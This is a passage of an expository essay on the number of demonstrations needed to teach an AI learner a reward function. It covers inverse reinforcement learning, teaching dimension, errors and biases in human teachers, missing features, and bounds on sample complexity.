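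Their better reply for human values is that people can know what they want without being able to write it down. Someone who wants a program to extract certain facts from web pages may recognise every correct extraction but be unable to specify the model that would find them. *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) similarly assumes that the true reward for a robot skill is often hard to define or known only implicitly.

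SCOT can partly work for such a teacher. It uses the weights only to compute the optimal policy, and then needs just that policy, the features and the transition rules. A person who could name the right action on every square could therefore run the rest of the algorithm without knowing any weights. Naming every action is realistic for 81 squares, but nobody can list what they would do in every situation they might face.

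Teachers can also practise on tasks where the reward is known. Sun and colleagues asked 20 novices to teach a robot arm by scoring eight of its movements. Half of them received guidance, which included seeing the ideal score next to their own as they practised teaching the arm to reach a point. The arm then learned 70% better from their scores on a different task, reaching a line, where they had no guidance. The novices got better at expressing a reward, but they never had to choose what to demonstrate, because the researchers drew the test movements at random.

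The results are also useful as a benchmark, and this use isn't circular because the researcher running a test knows the reward. Brown and Niekum propose using SCOT to measure how hard a task is to teach and to set a lower bound for learners that choose their own questions. Strictly, the lower bound is the size of the smallest sufficient set, which could be little more than half of SCOT's count on the 9 by 9 grids. For human values, such a bound would give the number of demonstrations below which teaching must fail, but it wouldn't show that a real teacher could succeed with that number.

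### Finding the right demonstrations

Knowing how to do a task is also different from knowing which demonstrations would teach it. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a game played on a board with six slots, each of which is empty or holds one of four grades of diamond. Better diamonds have more edges. The player must take the best diamond, or the rightmost of the best if there is a tie. The learner scores each slot with a weighted sum of its position and the number of edges on its diamond, then picks the slot with the highest score. There are 15,624 possible boards, yet two demonstrations, each showing the right choice on one board, are enough to teach the learner the game.

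If each grade of diamond has one more edge than the grade below, the teacher needs two boards. One must have a tie for the best diamond, which shows that positions further right score higher. The other must have the best diamond in slot 1 and a diamond exactly one grade lower in slot 6, which shows that one extra edge outweighs five places. Only 353 boards, or about one in 44, are of this second kind, so a teacher who picked boards at random would need about 44 demonstrations on average to show one.

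Those 353 boards are special only because of how the learner adds up position and edges, so a person could play this game perfectly for years without noticing that they are special. A teacher who didn't know this might put the best diamond in slot 5 and the next best in slot 6. This seemingly clear demonstration shows only that an extra edge outweighs one place, so the learner could still choose wrongly when the diamonds are further apart.

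Computers can do this search well in small problems if they have the target policy and know how the learner works. Bharti and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, but give an efficient method for finding a set whose size is within a factor of the smallest that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. Other kinds of teaching are harder to plan. In the model of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, it is NP-hard even to decide whether one positive example per hypothesis can be enough. When the target is a program, Telle and colleagues note, a teacher looking for a single sufficient example has infinitely many to try and may never finish. Searching sets of examples in order of total size helps, because there are only finitely many of each size.

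When the learner is a large neural network, researchers may have to find out by trial how many demonstrations it needs. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) studies people teaching robots to handle objects, with learners that turn visual input into movements. It distinguishes doing the task successfully from teaching it effectively, and judges demonstrations by what the robot learns from them. The researchers used the smallest number of demonstrations that had reliably produced good performance in practice.

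## What happens to the count when the teacher is an ordinary person?

An ordinary teacher may show uninformative examples, make occasional mistakes, or have biases that push their choices the same way every time. Uninformative examples and occasional mistakes usually raise the number of demonstrations the learner needs. Biases can lead the learner to the wrong reward however many demonstrations it sees.

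### Uninformative choices and random slips

When a teacher doesn't choose demonstrations to be informative, the number a learner needs depends on how often useful ones turn up by themselves. Suppose the learner needs to see a close decision that arises on one trip in 50, and the teacher simply goes about their day. The learner has to watch 50 trips on average to see such a decision, and 228 for a 99% chance of seeing one. A teacher who knew which trip was useful could show it straight away. The ratios of 16 and 8 that Cakmak and Lopes found measure this kind of difference. If the useful demonstration never turns up, no number of demonstrations is enough. For example, somebody who always starts from the bottom right of the six-cell grid never shows that the grey cell is bad enough to justify a detour.

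A slip can do more harm than wasting a demonstration, because the learner treats every half-space constraint as certain. If the teacher in the six-cell grid moves just once from the top right into the grey cell by mistake, the learner concludes that the penalty for grey is at most 2.539 times the penalty for white, which rules out the true reward. SCOT's guarantee doesn't cover such slips, so the learner has to treat each choice as fallible evidence, and the teacher has to repeat the important choices.

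Suppose the teacher makes the same comparison n times, such as detour against direct route, and gets it wrong with probability p each time. The learner goes with the majority. If p is below one half and the errors are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

P(the majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−2n(½ − p)²).

For a teacher who is wrong 20% of the time, the right-hand side is exp(−0.18n), which first falls below 1% at n = 26. This bound is conservative, and an exact calculation shows that 13 repeats are enough. The number of repeats needed per comparison rises slowly as comparisons are added. To keep the chance of any error across 17 comparisons below 1%, the bound requires 42 repeats of each, or 714 in total.

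Close decisions need far more repeats, and they are often the most worth showing. In a common model of slips, Boltzmann rationality, the odds of choosing the better option grow exponentially with the difference in value between the two. If people get one comparison wrong 20% of the time, the model implies an error rate of about 41% when the difference is a quarter as large. The bound then rises from 26 repeats to 313. A teacher who slips may therefore do better to show a clearer choice, even if it is less informative.

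Slips also carry some information. If the learner knows how error-prone the commuter is, it can infer that someone who forgets to avoid the school on one trip in five cares more about avoiding it than someone who forgets on two trips in five. If neither ever slipped, both would always avoid the school, and the learner couldn't tell which of them cared more.

### Biases that repetition doesn't remove

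Averaging works only if errors vary from one trip to the next. Suppose the route past the school takes 8 minutes and the detour takes 12, but the commuter always believes the detour takes 9. By taking the detour, they show that avoiding the school is worth at least one minute to them. A learner that assumes the commuter knows the real travel times concludes that it is worth at least four. If the true figure is two minutes, the learner is wrong, and a thousand more trips would make it more confident in the wrong answer.

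A teacher's bias does less harm if the learner knows about it, and it can even help the learner infer what the teacher values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which rewards lie beyond it, so their choice reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, and the learner can tell from their path where that reward is.

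Nobody has a complete model of human biases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that such a model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most IRL algorithms instead assume that people choose optimally, or nearly so with some random noise. They also tend to assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, although behavioural research suggests otherwise. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that the standard models are well known to be wrong in most applications, but that little research had examined the consequences.

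Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very small errors in the model of the teacher's behavior can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. A roughly correct model may therefore not be good enough.

Suppose one person takes the worse of two options once in a thousand choices, and another does so once in a million. They behave almost identically, but a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the difference in value between the options is twice as large for the second person. If the rare choices were due to distraction, their frequency would have nothing to do with what either person values.

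Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved.

### Telling goals from mistakes

A learner might try to work out both a person's biases and their reward from the same behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a learner can't separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) is the policy the person follows.

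Suppose the learner already has this policy in full, so it can predict what the person would do in every situation. Every possible reward still fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces the same policy. An AI system acting for the person therefore has no safe choice. Whatever it does, there is a reward that fits the policy and under which the system falls short of the best outcome by at least half as much as the worst possible behaviour could.

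In the six-cell grid, the learner knew that the teacher was optimal and was unsure only about the size of the grey penalty. Watching an optimal teacher in other environments could narrow that down, but watching a fallible person in other environments doesn't necessarily separate their goals from their mistakes.

A planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, so the natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, several absurd explanations are among the simplest. For the commuter, they would be:

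- The commuter wants nothing, and follows a fixed list of turns.
- The commuter wants only to make the turns on the list, and at each junction picks the most rewarding option.
- The commuter wants only to avoid the turns on the list, and at each junction picks the least rewarding option.

Each of these consists of the list and a few lines of code. Any other explanation has to produce the list too, so none can be much shorter.

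An explanation that people would accept also has to identify which choices are mistakes, and how large they are. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour doesn't settle such questions. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about which choices are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable explanation is therefore longer than the absurd ones.

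The conjecture is open to challenge, because human behaviour is complicated and even its shortest explanation may be long. If goals and imperfect planning really produce the commuter's turns, the shortest program that produces the list might also work through goals and planning. The argument also seems to imply that simplicity is a poor guide in physics, where it is in fact a good one, since a physicist could "explain" the universe as an empty void plus a law that lists everything that happens.

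This objection doesn't affect another part of the argument. If a pair (p, R) fits the person's behaviour, so does a pair in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans as though their wishes were reversed. The two reversals cancel out and add only a few symbols to the program. Physicists could also insert pairs of minus signs that cancel out, but this wouldn't matter because their predictions would stay the same. Reversing the reward and the planning leaves predictions of the person's behaviour unchanged too, but an AI system that pursued the reversed reward would do the opposite of what the person wants.

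Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that don't come from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For example, assuming that people are better at getting what they want than at getting its opposite would rule out the reversed reward. Ruling out subtler errors would take further assumptions.

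One such approach learns how people plan from tasks where the reward is known, then applies the result to tasks where it isn't. This assumes that people plan similarly in both. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps but, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties.

Observing how a person reaches a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win the money and think her hand is better than his, or want to flatter him by losing and think her hand is worse. She calls in both cases, but if she wants the money she estimates her chances from the cards, and if she wants to flatter Bob she estimates them from how he is behaving. An observer who could see these steps could tell which motive she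 had, but would need to know what each step represented. This is harder to establish for a brain than for a program with clearly named variables.

The small counts in earlier sections depend on the assumption that the teacher makes no mistakes. Somebody has to supply that assumption, and the learner needs SCOT's 17 actions in addition to it. More demonstrations can show that the assumption is false, if no reward fits them, but they can't show which assumption is correct.

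### How well people teach

People adapt their demonstrations when they know someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested this in two experiments with 60 online participants each. In the first, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves, and the partner didn't know which goal was correct.

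For two of the goals, one path made the destination clearer than another. Over three trials per goal, participants who were showing the task took the clearer path an average of 1.82 times, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing it. For the third goal, the researchers' model of teaching predicted no difference between the groups, but participants who were showing the task changed direction more often. They may have been trying to signal that they were heading straight for the goal.

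The second experiment was closer to teaching values, because participants had to convey a rule that someone else could use elsewhere. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. Everyone first practised working out which colours were safe and using that knowledge on a new grid. The researchers then told them which colours were safe and asked them to reach a goal. Half also learned that another person would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the participant's bonus.

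The participants who were teaching took roundabout paths across several safe colours, and sometimes stepped back and forth between them. On average, they returned 1.38 times to a tile they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times in the other group, but the two groups earned about the same number of points. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the paths come from someone doing the task. It inferred the rewards more accurately from the teaching participants' paths.

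Ho and colleagues partly protected the algorithm from misreading participants by not letting it assign a positive reward to any tile except the goal. Otherwise, it could have inferred that someone who kept returning to an orange tile enjoyed orange tiles. The task was also easy to teach, because participants knew the exact reward, detours over safe tiles carried no penalty, and picking out one of the eight possible rewards takes only three bits. The experiment shows that ordinary people can reduce the extra data that uninformative choices require. It doesn't show how they would do with a reward they couldn't state themselves.

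Training can improve people's teaching, at least on the task they practise. In the robot-arm experiment by Sun and colleagues, novices scored eight movements because the learner had eight weights to estimate, which makes its teaching dimension eight. The guided group practised in stages, learning first how the score depended on distance from the target and then how it depended on the size of the movement. On the task they had practised, errors in their scores fell by 83% and errors in the arm's learned path fell by 89%. The unguided group didn't improve significantly.

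The results on the new task were less clear. The errors in the guided group's scores fell by a statistically significant 64%, but the 70% improvement in the arm's path wasn't significant (p = 0.27), so the experiment doesn't establish that the arm learned any better. Sun and colleagues suggest that the path measure was less sensitive on this task because several policies earn the same reward.

The new task was also very similar to the old one, with the same arm and the same kind of reward, which penalized distance from the target and large movements. People wouldn't necessarily guess this formula. In one exercise, the movement that reached the target got the worst score because it was also the largest. The guided group learned the formula from correct scores shown on the screen. Nobody can display such scores for a person's own values, so this training would help people teach their values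 only if the skill carried over to a much less similar task.

Guidance could also tell people which examples to give, and in what order. Kondylidis, Rafanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Stop replacing salt with sugar!*, used a strategy for choosing and ordering examples to teach an AI agent to substitute ingredients in recipes. The agent reached half its full performance after 100 examples, although the full training set contained about 50,000. But a program chose the examples from a dataset, so the study doesn't show whether people could follow the same strategy.

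### A learner that expects to be taught

If a teacher chooses examples to be informative, the learner can draw conclusions from the choice itself. Brown and Niekum designed a learner that does this, called Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). It scores each candidate reward R by how well it accounts for the demonstrations D:

P(D | R) ∝ P_info(D | R) × the product of P((s,a) | R) over all pairs (s,a) in D.

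The method multiplies the ordinary Bayesian IRL score by an extra factor, P_info, which is high when the demonstrations D look like ones a good teacher of the reward R would have chosen. To compute P_info, the learner runs SCOT on R to get as many ideal demonstrations as D contains. It then measures how closely each set narrows the possible rewards down to those that fit R's optimal policy, and the difference between the two measurements is the gap. P_info is proportional to exp(−λ × gap). The parameter λ sets how strongly the learner expects informative examples, and at λ = 0 the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian IRL.

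Brown and Niekum compared the two methods with 50 random rewards on a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins. BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations, but SCOT had chosen all of them, so BIO-IRL's assumption about its teacher was correct.

An ordinary person could mislead this learner without making an error. Suppose again that each white cell in the six-cell grid carries a penalty of 1 and the grey cell a penalty of 4, and that the person happens to start from the bottom right. An ordinary Bayesian learner would infer that grey is no better than white, but leave open how much worse it is. BIO-IRL would also factor in that a teacher who strongly disliked grey could have started from the top right. It would therefore lean towards a mild dislike, under which the best route from the top right goes straight through the grey cell. The true penalty for that route is 5.41, compared with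 4.10 for the detour.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, analyse this kind of mistake. In their terms, a literal person simply does the task, while a pedagogic person chooses what to show the robot. The robot can assume that the person is either kind. In their example, the robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed but doesn't know about the grass. If both surfaces are fine with the person, a literal person walks on each half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

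Suppose the robot starts out undecided about whether grass is forbidden and sees someone take the pavement. It puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds if it assumes the person is literal, and at one if it assumes the person is pedagogic. If grass is actually allowed and a literal person just happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic assumption makes the robot certain of something false. The opposite mistake, treating a pedagogic person as literal, only leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

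Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking holds for any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff. Write U(human, robot) for that payoff, with P for pedagogic and L for literal. Then

U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P).

Each inequality follows from the definitions of the types. The first holds because the pedagogic robot responds in the best possible way to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot responds in the best possible way to a literal person. The worst combination is therefore a pedagogic robot, which assumes it is being taught, and a literal person, who isn't teaching.

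The literal robot has the better worst case, but the pedagogic robot could still do better on average if most people teach and the gain from recognising this is large. The ranking is therefore not enough to decide which robot to build.

Milli and Dragan therefore tested both robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. The literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that people varied, and the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, but it still beat the literal robot. Real teachers must therefore differ from the model in other ways too.

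A more accurate model of human teaching does not necessarily help a robot infer the reward. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted people's moves far better than either model alone but did not improve the robot's guesses about the reward. They also construct an example in which the model that predicts behaviour better leads to worse guesses. This result depends on a second error, because the robot starts out treating two rewards as equally likely when one is twice as common in the data. The less predictive model happens to offset that error. With the correct starting odds, the model that predicts behaviour better also leads to better guesses.

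These results favour having people try to teach while the robot interprets them literally. The robot still benefits from well-chosen demonstrations, and loses less when a person doesn't choose them well. But it can't achieve some of the smallest counts in teaching theory. For example, a learner who expects help can conclude from being shown one working machine that none is faulty. That learner would reach the same conclusion, without good reason, if an ordinary person had just pointed to the nearest machine.

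## Are human values a small family of weighted features?

The small numbers of examples needed to teach rewards all depend on the teacher and the learner sharing a list of features, which leaves only the weights to teach. Almost any set of values fits this form with the right features. But the features then contain most of the content of the values, and the learner still has to learn or be given those features.

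### The case for linear rewards

Brown and colleagues say the biggest assumption in their work on verification is that the reward is a weighted sum of features, but they don't consider it restrictive. A feature can be any function of the state, including one that a neural network has learned, in which case the weighted sum is the network's last layer. Abbeel and Ng point to an extreme case in which every action in every state has its own feature. A weighted sum of those features can express any reward.

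The person and the robot also have to share the same features. Brown and colleagues think this may be reasonable, because newer methods let a robot detect when its features can't explain what a person does and ask about the missing one. Suppose a robot watching the commuter has a feature for driving time but none for the school. One morning the commuter chooses a 12-minute route over an 8-minute one, which suggests that they don't mind longer drives. Another morning they refuse a detour that would add ten minutes, which suggests that they don't enjoy longer drives either. Only a weight of zero on driving time fits both choices. The robot then has good reason to ask what it is missing, because it can explain these deliberate choices only by assuming the commuter is completely indifferent.

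An imperfect list of features can still be useful. Abbeel and Ng show that if the features can't express the true reward exactly, the learner's loss grows only in proportion to the largest error in any state. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, give an explicit bound for their own algorithm. If the features can match the reward to within r in every state, the mismatch reduces the learner's total reward by at most 2r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When the reward is at most 1 per step, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), so an error of 0.01 per state reduces the learner's total by at most 2% of that maximum. Because the guarantee depends on the worst state, it is weak for a list that works almost everywhere but fails badly in one rare situation.

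Brown and colleagues also tried their verification tests in a driving simulator. The best tests built from synthetic preferences were 100% accurate, and one needed only six questions. A pilot with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate. Brown and colleagues take this as a hint that approximate features can be good enough, but a test that is wrong more than a quarter of the time is weak support for that.

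### Moving the difficulty into the features

Abbeel and Ng remark that the reward for driving is easy to state in English, since a driver is arguably just trying to maximize "personal happiness". If happiness were one of the learner's features, the reward would have a single positive weight and there would be nothing left to teach, but nobody knows how to calculate a driver's happiness from the positions of the cars. At the other extreme, someone could write down a separate feature for every action in every state without knowing anything about values. The weights would then have to encode all the information about values, and learning one weight would reveal nothing about the others. A small number of weights therefore doesn't mean that the values are simple, because the complexity may be in the features.

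Values that depend on context require more features. Suppose a speaker can tell a joke or offer condolences, at a party or at a funeral, and the learner has one feature for "joke" and one for "funeral". In either setting, the funeral feature is the same for both remarks, so the choice depends only on the weight for jokes. No pair of weights can make jokes better than condolences at parties and worse at funerals. A third feature, "joke at a funeral", solves the problem and keeps the reward linear. But 20 basic features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and somebody has to know which of these matter.

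Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the weighted sum but still treat the meaning of each value as something to learn. Their method starts with the names of the relevant values and has to learn both how well each outcome serves each value and how much weight a particular person gives each value. They tested it in two simulations. In one, about firefighters, the meanings were especially hard to learn. In the other, about choosing routes on a network based on Shanghai's roads, correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn.

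A learner might instead recover the features from behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, consider a person whose weights change over time, and look for the smallest set of features that can explain everything the person does. The method works on small grids, but it needs the person's policy, or a good estimate of it, and it assumes that few features are enough. Each feature it recovers is a table of scores for every action in every state, so it provides no scores for states outside the table.

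### The cost of a missing feature

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much harm a missing feature can do. The true reward is w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and the weights w have length 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that may drop some features or blend them together. The teaching risk is

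ρ = max of w·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

Here v is a change in the features that the learner can't see, and the risk is the most that such a change can add to the reward. It is 0 if the learner misses nothing that matters, and 1 if it misses everything that does. When A only drops some features, the risk is the square root of the sum of their squared weights. If three features have weights of 6/7, 3/7 and 2/7, for example, a learner that lacks only the third has a risk of 2/7, or about 0.29, and one that lacks only the first has a risk of about 0.86.

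Suppose the learner now imitates the teacher so well that the feature counts it can see differ from the teacher's by less than ε. Haug and colleagues prove that

loss < ε/σ + ρ·D.

D is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies. σ measures how much A shrinks the differences that the learner sees, and it equals 1 if A only drops features. More demonstrations can reduce ε but not the second term. D also grows with the range of outcomes that the learner can bring about, so a gap that is harmless in a robot on a small grid could be harmful in a system with more influence on its surroundings.

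Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells whose rewards, from left to right, are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell, so its teaching risk is 1. An optimal teacher goes to the right end and moves back and forth between the last two cells, earning an average reward of 0.75 per step. The mirror-image policy at the left end earns an average of −0.75 but visits the middle cell equally often, so a learner that matches what it can see may learn either policy.

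The teacher can reduce the learner's loss by giving a suboptimal demonstration, moving back and forth between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour. The learner may still copy the mirror image, but it then loses only 0.25 per step. The teacher must therefore know which features the learner lacks to choose the best demonstrations, and even those can't make this learner prefer right to left.

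The example also shows that we can't always rely on a robot to notice that a feature is missing. If the teacher stays near the middle cell, the learner can fully explain this by assuming that the middle cell is rewarding. The same can happen with a teacher who acts optimally. If the commuter's school is on the only narrow street in town and the robot has a feature for narrow streets, it will attribute every detour to the street's narrowness without suspecting that children are involved.

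Haug and colleagues prove that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the teacher's optimal policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, which ought to reveal that a feature is missing. But the proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the set has flat faces and corners. At a corner, the same policy is optimal for many different rewards, and some of these may use the wrong features.

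Haug and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone generally can't guarantee good performance when the learner is missing features. In their proposed scheme, the teacher also teaches features, starting with whichever reduces the risk most. A count of demonstrations doesn't include this teaching. The number of features needed depends on how unequal the weights are. If 1,000 features all had the same weight, the learner would need 990 of them to bring the risk down to 0.1. If ten features accounted for 99% of the sum of squared weights, those ten would be enough.

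### Linear rules that take a million examples

Even a learner with a complete list of features can be hard to teach. For example, suppose an assistant can accept or decline proposals, each with n yes/no features. If it accepts, its reward is a fixed amount plus the weights of the features present. If it declines, its reward is zero. This reward is linear, with n + 1 weights. The best policy is a linear threshold function, a rule that accepts a proposal when the weighted sum of its features reaches some cut-off.

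If the right policy is to decline everything, the teacher has to show the assistant all 2ⁿ combinations of n binary features. If the teacher leaves one out, the assistant can't exclude a rule that accepts only that combination. This rule is linear, because it can count the features that match the combination and accept only when all of them do, and it agrees with everything the teacher has shown. With 20 features, it takes 1,048,576 refusals to teach a reward with 21 weights. No threshold function can need more than 2ⁿ examples, and *On Boolean threshold functions with minimum specification number* (Lozin, Zamaraev and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the known worst case.

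Irrelevant features make a rule harder to teach. If we add one, the teacher has to show each necessary example twice, once with the feature and once without it. Otherwise a small weight on that feature could change the answer in the case the teacher didn't show. Each irrelevant feature therefore doubles the number of examples needed. The rule "decline if anyone would get hurt" takes two examples when harm is the only feature, and 1,048,576 when there are 19 others that don't matter. Absolute prohibitions, which apply whatever else is true, are among the hardest linear rules to teach with examples.

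Most linear rules are much easier to teach. In 1995 Anthony, Brightwell and Shawe-Taylor proved that every threshold function needs at least n + 1 examples and that the average is at most n². They also showed that n + 1 examples are enough for rules that use every feature and consider them one at a time, such as "accept if the user asked for it, or if it is both cheap and reversible". *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (Anthony, 2026) lowers the upper limit on the average to 2n. With 20 features, the average is therefore between 21 and 40. At most about one rule in 26,000 can need all 1,048,576 examples, since otherwise the average would exceed 40.

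This average gives every possible rule equal weight, but people's values aren't a random draw from all possible rules. People hold absolute prohibitions, and most features that could matter to somebody make no difference to any particular decision. A designer's short list of features risks leaving out something important, which the teaching risk measures, but a long list makes exact teaching harder because most of its features will be irrelevant.

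Further knowledge can avoid this problem. If the assistant knew that each feature could only count in favour of a proposal, one refusal of a proposal with all 20 features would show that it should decline everything. Syed and Schapire's algorithm uses this kind of knowledge of which features are good and which are bad. The designer could also settle for a rule that is nearly always right, since the number of random examples needed for a given accuracy grows only roughly in proportion to n. But a rule that is right on 99% of the combinations of 20 features could still accept more than 10,000 proposals that it should decline.

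### Are values learnable only if they have few dimensions?

A 2026 forum post, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that AI can learn human values only because those values have few dimensions. It claims that evolution had to steer behaviour through a few channels so that tiny genetic changes could adjust it. Compressing motivation this way loses information, which would explain why people are inconsistent, but it leaves few enough dimensions for a learner to infer.

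The post supports this with a theorem from Abbeel and Ng, whose learner watches random trajectories from an expert and tries to perform about as well. The number of trajectories in the theorem is

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features, ε the permitted loss in total reward compared with the expert, and δ the permitted probability of failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this comes to about 1.2 × 10⁸ trajectories for 10 features and 2.1 × 10¹⁰ for 1,000. The post concludes that if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, "we are doomed".

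But the theorem shows that this many trajectories are enough, not that the learner needs them. The post's main text calls them "necessary", though its footnote states the theorem correctly. For the grids in Abbeel and Ng's experiments, with 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives about a billion trajectories for the same error and failure probability. In practice, the learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few, and it needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng told it which features had non-zero weights. In a driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration were enough for it to imitate each of five driving styles, including hitting as many cars as possible.

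The formula's strong dependence on the number of features also comes largely from the method of proof. The learner has to estimate how often the expert meets each feature. Abbeel and Ng require the whole list of estimates to be close to the true list in straight-line distance, so each estimate has to be more precise as the list grows. But they also assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The error in the total reward therefore can't exceed the largest error in any single estimate, and a long list needs hardly more precision than a short one. Syed and Schapire's bound takes advantage of this:

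m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

where ε′ is a third of ε if there are no other sources of error. The number of features now appears only inside the logarithm. Syed and Schapire believe that the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

The choice of error matters even more. The reward in the theorem can be as large as 1 at every step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the total can reach 100. An error of 0.1, which the post describes as a tolerance of 10%, is therefore 0.1% of the maximum, and a tolerance of 10% would be an error of 10.

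| Bound | Permitted error | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Syed and Schapire | 0.1 | 110 million | 190 million |
| Abbeel and Ng | 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire | 10 | 11,000 | 19,000 |

The bottom two rows allow a loss of 10% of the maximum total. With this tolerance, the better bound guarantees that 19,000 trajectories are enough for 1,000 features, instead of 21 billion. That is less than twice its figure for 10 features, and fewer trajectories may be enough. Syed and Schapire assume that no weight is negative. Dropping that assumption roughly doubles the number of features, which raises their figures by 12% at most.

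The number of features does set a minimum number of constraints when the learner has to find the exact set of rewards that fit the teacher's policy. Anthony's paper notes that a cone in k dimensions needs at least k half-spaces if it contains no complete line. With fewer constraints, the learner could shift some combination of the weights by any amount in either direction without contradicting a demonstration. A reward with 1,000 features therefore takes at least 1,000 half-space constraints, unless some shifts in the weights never affect behaviour. On a grid with four moves, each state-action pair supplies at most three constraints, so the learner needs at least 334 pairs, which is far more than 17 but far fewer than billions.

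So the theorem gives no reason to think that values must have few dimensions to be learnable. They might have few anyway, which would make the weights easier to teach.

### Few components, complicated concepts

The forum post cites two studies of language models as evidence that human values are a small family of weighted features. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* breaks preferences into 2,048 perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much variation each explains. Of the top 100 directions, most of those that predict preferences well rank above 40th. *Alignment is Localized* examines how preference training changes a model's internal activity, and finds that four components, which account for about 15% of the variance, reproduce nearly all of the training's effect.

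These results suggest that a few weights can capture much of what distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. But the components are directions inside models that had already learned a lot about people from text. One commenter on the post compares this with a model that has a single direction for "elephant". Nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one 16-bit number, because the number is useful only to something that already has the concept.

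Another commenter accepts this but points out that the concept can't be unlimited in size. An entire model with 8 billion parameters fits into about 8 gigabytes, and it represents much else besides goodness. But 8 gigabytes is a very loose upper bound, and it is well within the earlier estimate of 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes for human values. Human values could therefore have few components and still fit Yudkowsky's complexity-of-value thesis, which also counts the information in the concepts that the components refer to.

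The evolutionary argument has a similar gap. In a discussion of *The Big Picture of Alignment (Talk Part 1)*, a commenter asks how the complexity thesis fits with the small size of the genome. The genome might have room for only tens or hundreds of simple components, each about as complex as a crude face detector, to encode whatever generates human values and can't be learned from the environment. A reply suggests that a brain with simple built-in rewards can still learn complicated values from a lifetime of complicated experience, just as an AI system can learn complicated behaviour from a simple training objective, so the size of the built-in part doesn't limit how complex people's values can become.

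*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) develops a version of this view. It proposes that human values are mainly concepts people learn through language, and that the brain stores them as webs of association instead of a fixed set of built-in quantities. The essay is, by its own account, speculative and probably wrong in many details. If its main idea is right, the features in a person's reward depend on the language and culture they grew up in, and a learner would have to know much of that culture before it could interpret the weights.

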